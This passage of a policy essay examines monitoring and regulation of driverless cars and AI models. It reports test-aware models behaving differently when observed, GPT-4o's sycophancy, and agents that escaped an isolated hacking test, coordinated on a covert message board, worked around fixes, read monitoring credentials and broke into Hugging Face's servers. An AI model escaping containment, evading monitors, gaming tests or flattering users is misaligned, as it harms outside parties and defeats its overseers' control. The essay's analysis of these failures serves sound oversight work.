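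There is much less evidence about deaths. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet with one death over that distance could have a true death rate between about a hundredth of the national average and almost twice that average.

Waymo's cars have already been involved in a fatal crash, so they may be further from RAND's target of 275 million miles without a death than they seem. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. Nobody could reasonably blame the Waymo, but a count that ignores fault has to include the crash. RAND's calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo updates its software often, and one of those updates caused the school-bus violations.

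The best evidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer people is indirect. Many deaths happen in the same kinds of crash that cause serious injuries, so a 95% reduction in the two combined makes a lower death rate likely. But a rare fault that causes unusually deadly crashes could make the death rate higher than the combined figure suggests. The freeway and floodwater recalls involved faults of that kind, though Waymo limited where its cars could go before it finished the repairs. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the cars' dependence on city roads mapped in advance. We cannot infer from good results on these streets how the cars would perform on a snowy rural road.

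Waymo says that before each release it uses its safety case to judge whether its cars are safe enough, and that it uses the crash record afterwards to check whether this process works. IIHS's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but says that the present data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

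### Connecting monitoring to the safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for automated products first published in 2020, offers a way to catch problems that crash reports miss. Philip Koopman, the critic of bootstrapping, led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case, with safety performance indicators to check its claims in service. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim it checks no longer counts as justified.

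A safety case might claim that a car wrongly passes a stopped school bus at most once in 10,000 encounters. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the number were 3,000, a fleet with the claimed violation rate would average 1.2 violations in four weeks, and the chance of five or more would be less than 1%. The company could therefore set the threshold at five violations in four weeks. At 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone would have crossed it within a month.

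Waymo noticed the problem about that quickly without any public threshold, so the indicator would have helped more with deciding what to do next. If the safety case had committed Waymo in advance to stop driving during bus hours after five violations, until it had justified the claim again, the company and the school district would not have had to argue in November about whether it should stop. The threshold could also have triggered a report to NHTSA, which instead found out from the press.

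Writing down the claim also gives developers something to test before release. In this example, Austin's violations alone amount to one in 2,000 encounters. A release that fails that often has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 6,000 simulated encounters, if the simulation is realistic. This fault was common enough for testing to find, unlike the rare ones that would take hundreds of years to detect.

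UL 4600 is voluntary in the United States and does not set a required level of safety. A company could set its thresholds so high that they are never crossed, which is a good reason for a regulator or independent assessor to approve them. A company also cannot use an indicator to check a claim that nobody thought to make. Cruise could have monitored how often its cars moved after hitting a pedestrian, but only if somebody had first realised that the cars should stay still.

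## What monitoring of general-purpose AI can detect

The developer of a driverless car knows that it will drive and can list many of the things it must not do. A general-purpose AI model may write software for a bank and also advise a tenant about eviction. Its developer cannot foresee every use, let alone test it. This makes monitoring appealing, but somebody still has to recognise failures, which is hard if nobody has specified what the model should do.

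### Why tests can miss what use reveals

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains why testing before release is not enough. Developers mostly test models in controlled settings, which leave out much of what happens in real use. A test question might be a single clear sentence about how long a tenant has to answer an eviction notice, while a real tenant may ask after 20 angry messages about the landlord and attach a photograph that cuts off the date. Models can also give different answers to the same question, so a model that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

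Some models can also tell when someone is testing them, so they may behave differently in real use. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one real conversation in 1,000, but recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. If it recognised no tests, 3,000 test conversations would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. Because only 300 of them go unrecognised, the chance falls to 26%. If no failures appear, the assessor can claim only that the model fails in at most about one conversation in 100. An assessor who doesn't know how many tests the model recognised will not realise this, and if it recognised them all, running more would not help.

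This is probably the strongest argument for monitoring general-purpose AI, because a model's behaviour in real conversations is what matters. But monitoring does not entirely remove the problem. Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour among the barriers to monitoring, since a model might also behave differently when it detects that someone is watching. If developers could monitor all use, a model that behaved well only under observation would still behave well in practice, but they do not see a great deal of that use.

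### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, real use revealed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. On 24 and 25 April, the company rolled out an updated version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

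OpenAI's staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was gone about five days after its release began. Waymo's school-bus update took eight weeks, but OpenAI already had an earlier version it could restore.

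Before release, the model had generally done well on the standard tests of its abilities and behaviour. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

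The A/B test was small-scale field monitoring, and it failed because it measured users' approval. Suppose users gave a thumbs-up to 80% of the answers they rated from the old version and 83% from the new one. The flattery would look like an improvement, and a larger trial would make the developer more confident in that mistaken conclusion. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training, and believes this probably made the model more agreeable. The test therefore relied on the same kind of feedback that had probably helped cause the problem. Releasing a product to a few users first limits harm only if the developer measures something that gets worse when the product gets worse.

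Wider use revealed the fault within days, as supporters of monitoring would expect. But the fault was common enough for an ordinary test to find, and OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. Finding it in use also exposed many people to it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users. If the update had led one in 100,000 of them to do something harmful, that would have been 5,000 people.

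OpenAI also learned from how people used ChatGPT that they were asking it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This would have been difficult to learn from tests. A developer that does not know how people use its model cannot tell which tests it is missing.

### Gaps in present monitoring

Rao and colleagues wrote their report, NIST AI 800-4, for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST. The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, including model developers, companies that use the models, and independent evaluators. Two reviewers sorted remarks from the workshops and extracts from 87 papers by theme. The report is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how often each difficulty causes harm to go unnoticed. Its literature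 review also ended in June 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

The report divides monitoring into six categories. The table applies them to a hypothetical chatbot that a housing charity has built on a general-purpose model. The chatbot answers 10,000 questions from tenants each week.

| Category | What the charity might check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether answers about notice periods are still correct |
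| Operational | Whether the chatbot stays available when many tenants use it at once |
| Human factors | Whether tenants understand the answers and know that they come from a machine |
| Security | Whether someone can trick the chatbot into revealing another tenant's details |
| Compliance | Whether the charity's use of the chatbot follows privacy law |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether tenants who use the chatbot are more likely to keep their homes |

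Human factors got more attention in the workshop than in the literature, and security got less. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers may have neglected how people interact with these systems.

The most basic gap is the lack of ground truth, a reliable record of the right answers. The charity has nothing like the radiologists' reports in the CT example, and the right answer to a tenant's question may depend on a lease that its staff have never seen. It could pay a lawyer to check 100 answers a week. If one answer in 1,000 is seriously wrong, ten tenants a week get bad advice, but the lawyer will find a bad answer only about once every ten weeks, after about 100 tenants have received one.

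Asking the tenants would not help much. Workshop participants said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. A tenant who is told they have 30 days to reply, when they really have 14, may be happy with the answer and ignore the survey.

Without ground truth, a developer may also fail to notice drift, a change that makes the model less accurate over time. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, distinguishes two kinds that matter here. In data drift, the inputs change. After a flood, for example, many tenants might ask whether they must pay rent on a home they cannot live in. In concept drift, the relationship between the input and the right answer changes, as it would if a new law extended the notice period from 14 days to 30.

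Naveed and colleagues explain that monitoring tools often use shifts in the data as a substitute for measuring accuracy, because the right answers are unavailable. At the charity, such a tool would raise an alarm after the flood even if the chatbot handled the new questions well. It would probably miss the change in the law, because tenants would keep asking the same questions and the chatbot would keep giving the same answers, which would now be wrong. A staff member who follows housing law would be more likely to notice that the answers were out of date.

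Even when somebody finds a wrong answer, its cause can be hard to identify if the logs are scattered. The charity's website may store the conversation, while a cloud company stores a record of which leaflets the chatbot looked up and the model's developer stores the model's output. The cause could be an outdated leaflet or a mistake by the model. To find out which, the charity has to match all three records, but the other companies may have deleted theirs or be unable to share them. The problem is worse with AI agents, which use other software to carry out long tasks, because one task can leave records in many places.

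Poor sharing of incidents keeps organisations from learning from one another. Suppose the model cites a court form that does not exist, and 200 charities each see this once. Each may dismiss it as a fluke, although together they have strong evidence of a fault. In aviation, their reports would go to an authority that could see the pattern. Rao and colleagues cite work that finds no central body for reporting AI flaws, and note that existing incident databases all use different criteria. Some participants did not know where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to a conventional security flaw. Others said that companies have little incentive to report, though recent incident-reporting laws may change this.

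More money would close some of these gaps. The charity could have its lawyer check 1,000 answers a week and find the first serious mistake in about one week instead of ten. But participants described the high cost of thorough monitoring, a shortage of qualified staff, and pressure to release products quickly. They also worried about privacy, because a company that stores every conversation to check for harm will have a record of every user's troubles.

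### How long detection took in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit security flaws, according to its technical report. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The agents escaped, apparently to look for answers to the test, and ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

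Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses language models to pick out real threats from large numbers of security signals. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on Saturday 11 July and that the company cut off their access on Monday 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began.

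OpenAI had received several earlier signs of trouble. Since May, agents had been using an internal server for software packages as a message board to leave each other requests and share what they found.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response | Days until OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still using the board a month later | 55 |
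| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to the hacking test and let it continue | 23 |
| 5 July | The server had failed under heavy use by agents | Staff took it offline and blocked the flaws they found, and testing resumed on 7 July | 15 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with the break-in | It cut off access and published a warning on 16 July | 7 |
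| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated, stopped the test and made the connection the next day | 1 |

The monitoring tools worked better than these delays suggest. The alert on 27 June came only a day after agents had taken control of the server, and the people who investigated it correctly identified the test as the source but saw no reason to stop it. In early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents also did not understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response.

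The repair in July was also incomplete. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found, but on 8 July the agents set up a new message board and began reaching the internet through a different flaw. Engineers repaired the server without changing the agents' tendency to look for ways around obstacles, which OpenAI later found its training had sometimes rewarded. Two conditions of the observe-and-repair argument were not met, because the repair left part of the cause in place and testing resumed after two days.

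Neither company could have explained the attack quickly on its own. Hugging Face could see the damage but did not know whose model had caused it. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, but it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the companies compared findings. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen login credentials that OpenAI had discovered, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. If Hugging Face had kept the attack secret, OpenAI would probably have taken longer to understand the alerts of 19 July.

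These delays do not show how quickly OpenAI would notice harm from a product on sale. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype OpenAI never intended to release, and neither model had the safeguards used in customers' versions. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it normally uses in customers' versions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during the same test. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own tests of a failure it already knew about.

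The case also shows that a model can put people outside the company at risk before it is released. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. A regulator that starts monitoring at release would miss such incidents, and one that demands more pre-release testing should also ask how the developer will contain the tests.

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams on call for serious alerts cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The FAA took the opposite approach with the 737 MAX, allowing it to keep flying until the agency had evidence of danger. Agents can still do a lot in an hour, however. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions over roughly five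 days, or about 150 an hour.

OpenAI also says that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be true, but it is easier to design an alarm for an attack that has already happened. To judge the system, an outsider would also need to know how many false alarms it raises. The people who received the alert in June let the test continue. The system also examines models' written reasoning, and developers report that such monitoring has limits in what it can detect. Outside reviewers have not settled the question of the early warnings either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

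Another reason for outside checks is that an AI system may gain access to the tools that monitor it. According to Axios, the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool. A company that relies on monitoring to contain an AI system has to prevent that system from accessing the monitoring.

### What a developer cannot see

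OpenAI could at least search its own records and shut its models down. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often cannot do either. A copy running on someone else's computers sends no records to the developer. One workshop participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

The observe-and-repair argument requires engineers to be able to repair every copy of a system, but they cannot do this for an open-weight model. Suppose 1,000 organisations run an open-weight model that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. If the developer publishes a corrected version and 700 of them install it, the other 300 copies keep the fault, and the developer may not know who has them. The organisations can monitor their own copies, and some will do it well, but anyone who downloaded the model to cause harm has no reason to report that harm.

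This independence also has benefits. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers, and did in hours what would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company, and GLM-5.2's developer could not see what the model was doing.

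A company that offers its model only over the internet can see more, but it still misses much of the outcome when people use the model through other firms' products. The developer of the model behind the housing chatbot could see a tenant's question about notice periods and the model's reply, but not that the tenant later missed the deadline and lost the home. The charity might hear about the eviction but may not know that the developer changed the model the week before. Privacy promises to business customers can also prevent a developer from sharing what it does see. Even an organisation can't see some of its own employees' AI use, because they use personal accounts.

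Better tools for analysing conversations would not fully solve this. Rao and colleagues discuss Clio, which Anthropic uses to study patterns in how people use its models. Clio's creators acknowledge that it cannot be certain what a user intends. For example, a novelist and a murderer might ask much the same question about how a poison works. Clio's creators also warn that conversations do not directly show an AI system's full effects on society.

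Slow or widespread harm is even harder to detect, because there may be no incident to report. Suppose the housing chatbot is slightly too cautious, which reduces the share of tenants who contest an eviction from 50% to 48%. If 100,000 tenants facing eviction use it in a year, 2,000 fewer will go to court. Every conversation might look sensible to a lawyer, and no tenant would know that a different answer might have led them to contest the eviction.

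Researchers could find this effect by comparing tenants who used the chatbot with similar tenants who did not. They would need about 9,800 tenants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and would have to follow them until their cases ended. They would also need to start while the chatbot is in limited use, because a comparison group will be hard to find once every housing charity uses it.

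## What AI laws and developers require before and after release

Most AI laws tie their main duties to a model's release, but OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models, and three American states have passed laws about the most capable models.

| Law | Before release | Afterwards | Can an authority stop or reverse a release? |
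|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Risk management, technical documents and a conformity assessment | Monitoring under a written plan, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for the worst | Yes, national authorities can order a system off the market |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (enforceable since August 2026) | Evaluation of the model and reduction of its risks | Further risk reduction, incident reports and answers to the Commission's questions | Yes, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
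| California's SB 53 (in force) | A published safety framework, and a transparency report by the day of release | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same framework and report, and a statement identifying the company | Incident reports within 72 hours | No |
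| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027, with the framework and audit from January 2028) | A similar framework and report | Incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and a yearly independent audit | No |

### The EU can withdraw a model but does not approve it first

The EU AI Act classifies software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan as high-risk. Before selling such a system, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. For most stand-alone uses, the provider does this check itself. A company could therefore start selling its ranking software before any authority had accepted the evidence for it, although an authority could later order it off the market.

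Even these duties have not started. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them because the technical standards were unfinished. The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already regulate.

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations falls in this group. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Of the laws in the table that are now in force, only the Act lets an authority take a frontier model off the market. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval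 before release.

Developers mostly comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, but Martino Lena objects that it leaves them to define much of what they must disclose. For example, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. Suppose a model receives 100 dangerous tasks, completes 20, fails at 30 and refuses 50. OpenAI's method gives a score of 70%, while counting refusals as failures gives 20%. OpenAI's method is the more cautious one because it is more likely to overstate the danger than to miss it. But a regulator comparing two companies' models has to know how each company counted refusals.

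OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, treating the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) as the main safeguard. Martino Lena wants the Commission's AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgements, and to have developers justify each one. Developers would still make the decisions, but the decisions would be easier to challenge.

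### Three states require disclosure

California's SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a framework that explains how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk and what they do about it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

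By the day of release, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them, but neither document needs anyone's approval.

The law does require a company to keep its own promises. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until outside experts have tested the model's safeguards. If the company skips those tests, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. However, the company could first remove the promise from its framework, and would then have 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. A $1 million penalty is also less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company with these duties.

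Governor Kathy Hochul complained that New York's original law would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature rewrote it on California's model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The main difference is that New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days.

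New York also requires a large developer to file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement gives the company's identity, contact details and, for some companies, ownership. It does not address whether the model is safe. The state's financial regulator can write further rules, so the requirements may grow.

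Illinois adds an independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) explains that the auditor must know about the safety of frontier models and report each year on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The auditor might find that a company skipped the biological tests in its framework, but a company whose framework required only weak tests could pass by running them all. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but the Act does not let the state or the auditor stop a release.

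Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard because developers operate nationwide. If so, that standard consists of published promises and later reports.

### Washington considers clearance before release

In the spring of 2026, the federal government moved towards approving AI models before release, then backed away. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company restricted access to it. Soon afterwards, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared a planned review of new models to the FDA's approval of drugs. An early draft of Trump's executive order on AI would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

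*Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes an order that President Trump was due to sign on 21 May. By then the order had become voluntary. A leaked draft asked for access to models 90 days before launch and expressly ruled out any licensing requirement. Trump cancelled the signing anyway, saying the order "could have been a blocker" in the race with China. Görgen also questions the comparison with the FDA because an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), would have tested the models in secret.

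Trump signed a weaker order on 2 June. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their products. He also expected the review to apply only to models with much greater hacking abilities than earlier ones, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The White House completed the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

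Thirty days of testing may be enough to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, but it is less useful for showing that the model rarely fails. If the government ran 10,000 representative tests a day and saw no failures, it could be 95% confident after 30 days that the model fails less than once in 100,000 uses. If people then used the model a billion times a day, it could still fail up to 10,000 times a day.

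On 29 September, after the summer's incidents, six companies signed the voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers. Each company will have internal controls that track its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members that makes sure the company fixes the problems the others find. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding".

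The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for the internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors may therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against.

Several proposals in Congress go further and differ in who must produce the evidence. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants developers of high-risk systems to demonstrate safety in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release. She has not yet introduced this framework as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

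The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the NSA 30 days to examine a model, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An understaffed NSA would therefore not hold up a release, but it might let a dangerous model through.

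Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden of proof on the government. The Department of Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has done that much harm. Outside evaluators would have to report imminent risks to the department within 72 hours, which might give it the evidence it needed. Even so, the government would need evidence of danger before stopping a model, much as the FAA did before grounding the 737 MAX.

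A Senate draft reported in September would also let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would override state AI laws too, so if Congress passed the override but dropped the power to block models, companies could end up with fewer duties than they have now.

### Safety cases for frontier models

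Before any of these laws took effect, Buhl and colleagues proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers of the most capable models write safety cases. Their basic principle is that a developer should be able to explain why it thinks a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Companies could use the cases for their own decisions, and regulators could require them. The idea is still new for AI, and in March 2026 Feakins, Habli and Morgan called the debate about it "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

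Unlike a transparency report, a safety case has to connect the test results to a conclusion. A developer might report that its model failed all 200 tests of its ability to help design a pathogen. A safety case would also have to explain why nobody could get better results with more time, better tools or a modified version of the model. A reviewer could challenge that explanation, which is difficult when a company publishes only the results.

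In September 2026, OpenAI said that safety cases should precede further frontier training runs. A company would then have to write its safety case before the model existed, so much of it would concern the environment in which the model is trained and tested. For a run in which agents practise hacking, the company might claim that the agents cannot reach the internet and that staff would stop them within an hour if they did. Engineers could test those claims with existing models, but the new model may find a way out that the existing ones missed.

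Westover (2026) opposes relying on safety cases to decide how fast AI should advance. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written on 30 November for the AI Futures Project, a research group, Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Westover thinks the judgements would be confusing and open to dispute, and everyone involved would be under pressure to keep going. Westover expects auditors to approve dangerous models, which would endorse companies carrying on as before.

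When nobody can make a compelling case, the rule will stop the company only if the people who judge the case are able to refuse it. FedRAMP's reviewers felt unable to refuse GCC High. A frontier developer with billions of dollars invested in its next model would probably put its auditors under even more pressure. This makes Westover's prediction plausible, even if the theoretical claim proves too pessimistic.

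Westover also thinks that blocking dangerous releases would slow development too late. A company that waits until its model is nearly too dangerous may be unable to stop in time, and rival companies and governments would have little time to agree on a joint pause. If a company had to halt whenever it found serious danger, it would also have a reason to avoid the tests most likely to reveal it.

As a temporary measure, Westover would restrict AI research directly. One option is to bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. Another is to cap the computing power they use for it, perhaps at a tenth of its level at the end of 2026. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security and researchers would work on better ways to assess risk.

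An advantage of such a limit is that an inspector could check it without judging whether a model is safe. But nobody has derived the six months or the 10% from an estimate of risk. A company could obey both limits and still release a dangerous model, or have to wait when its next model would have been harmless. Westover accepts that assessing risk is important for choosing the right pace, so the limits are a way to gain time until somebody can assess it well.

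### The argument for lighter rules before release

The best argument for asking less before release is that lawmakers do not yet know what to ask for. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that an early rule may lock in a requirement that does not work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. The report defends SB 53 as a way out because the law makes companies reveal how they manage risk and lets the government check their claims, so that lawmakers can then write better rules.

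Two recent cases support the first half of the argument. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems because the standards were not ready, and New York rewrote its AI law before it took effect because the duties were too vague. If California had required a particular test for dangerous capabilities, a model that could recognise when it was being tested might have made the requirement useless within a year.

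Officials could also misuse the power to approve models. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warns that early government access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk shortly before Mythos appeared. Westover similarly worries that vague standards for safety cases would make it easy to favour one company over another.

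But if disclosure is supposed to produce the evidence for later rules, it has to capture the right events. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm that the law calls catastrophic. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a much higher catastrophic risk. Aviation authorities learn a great deal from near misses, but California may never hear about many of those involving AI. The public will learn even less, since the state keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only an anonymous yearly summary. Ziosi and colleagues do not regard SB 53 as final, and they want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

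This argument also holds only if the government can act on what it learns. It usually can when the model is hosted, meaning that people use it over the internet while the developer keeps the weights.

### Releases that cannot be undone

The Commission can order a recall after a developer publishes a model's weights, but nobody can collect the copies. If monitoring reveals a dangerous flaw 30 days after release, the developer of a hosted model can switch it off, limiting people's exposure to 30 days. If the weights are public and people use them at the same rate for three years, the flaw can do harm for about 36 times as long. To keep the expected harm the same, a regulator that would accept a 1% chance of such a flaw in the hosted model should accept less than 0.03% in the open one.

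None of the three state laws makes this distinction. California counts releasing a model's weights as deployment, so the developer must publish a transparency report by that day, as it would for a hosted model that it could later withdraw.

A developer could offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights after a few safe months. The hosted period would reveal many ordinary faults, but it would be weak evidence about misuse once the weights are public. The hosted model has filters, and the company can ban users who try to build weapons. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. The hosted service's safety record therefore doesn't cover the conditions after the weights are published, much as Ariane 4's record did not cover Ariane 5's flight path.

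Buhl and colleagues' proposal can deal with this, because a safety case for a hosted service would not cover open weights. The developer would need a new one, arguing that the model is safe even after someone has removed its safeguards. Tests on deliberately modified versions could support that claim for a model that lacks dangerous abilities. If the model can do serious harm without its safeguards, the developer has little basis for the claim and should not publish the weights. OpenAI's proposal would need the same second case, since an argument that a training run is safe does not cover what others might do with the trained model.

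Supporters of lighter rules can reasonably argue that open-weight models usually trail the best hosted ones, so by the time a company publishes weights with a certain ability, other companies may have offered that ability for months. If nothing terrible has happened, that is some evidence about the open model, although it again comes from models with safeguards. Open weights also help defenders, as they did when Hugging Face analysed the July attack. This case for lighter rules fails for the first open model with a dangerous new ability, because monitoring could only reveal harm that people could no longer prevent.

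Westover's temporary limits would slow the arrival of such a model but would not stop a company from publishing one it had already trained. Westover does draw attention to theft, which is another irreversible kind of release. If a foreign government steals a model's weights, the developer cannot recall that copy, and nobody has written a safety case for it. A rule that takes effect only when a company chooses to release a model would come too late to prevent theft before release. California and Illinois require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights.

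### Harm before release

The meaning of "release" also matters for models that stay inside the company. California's law uses the word "deploy", which it defines as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Buhl and colleagues define the word more broadly, to include a developer applying its own model to certain real-world tasks.

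| Event | Deployment under California's law? | Deployment in Buhl and colleagues' sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers start using the model over the internet | Yes | Yes |
| The developer publishes the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Outside experts evaluate the model | No | Arguably, because some outsiders can use it |
| The company's engineers use the model to write software | No | Yes |
| Staff test the model's hacking skills in isolation | No | Probably not |
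| A thief copies the weights | No | No |

The attack on Hugging Face began during an isolated test, so California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to produce a transparency report for the models involved. The law does require a large developer's framework to address the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The framework that Illinois requires must cover internal use too, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

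It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack as a critical safety incident. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The attack could still count if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a much higher catastrophic risk. But the law excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, not an escape from its own controls, so a lawyer could argue for or against applying the exclusion.

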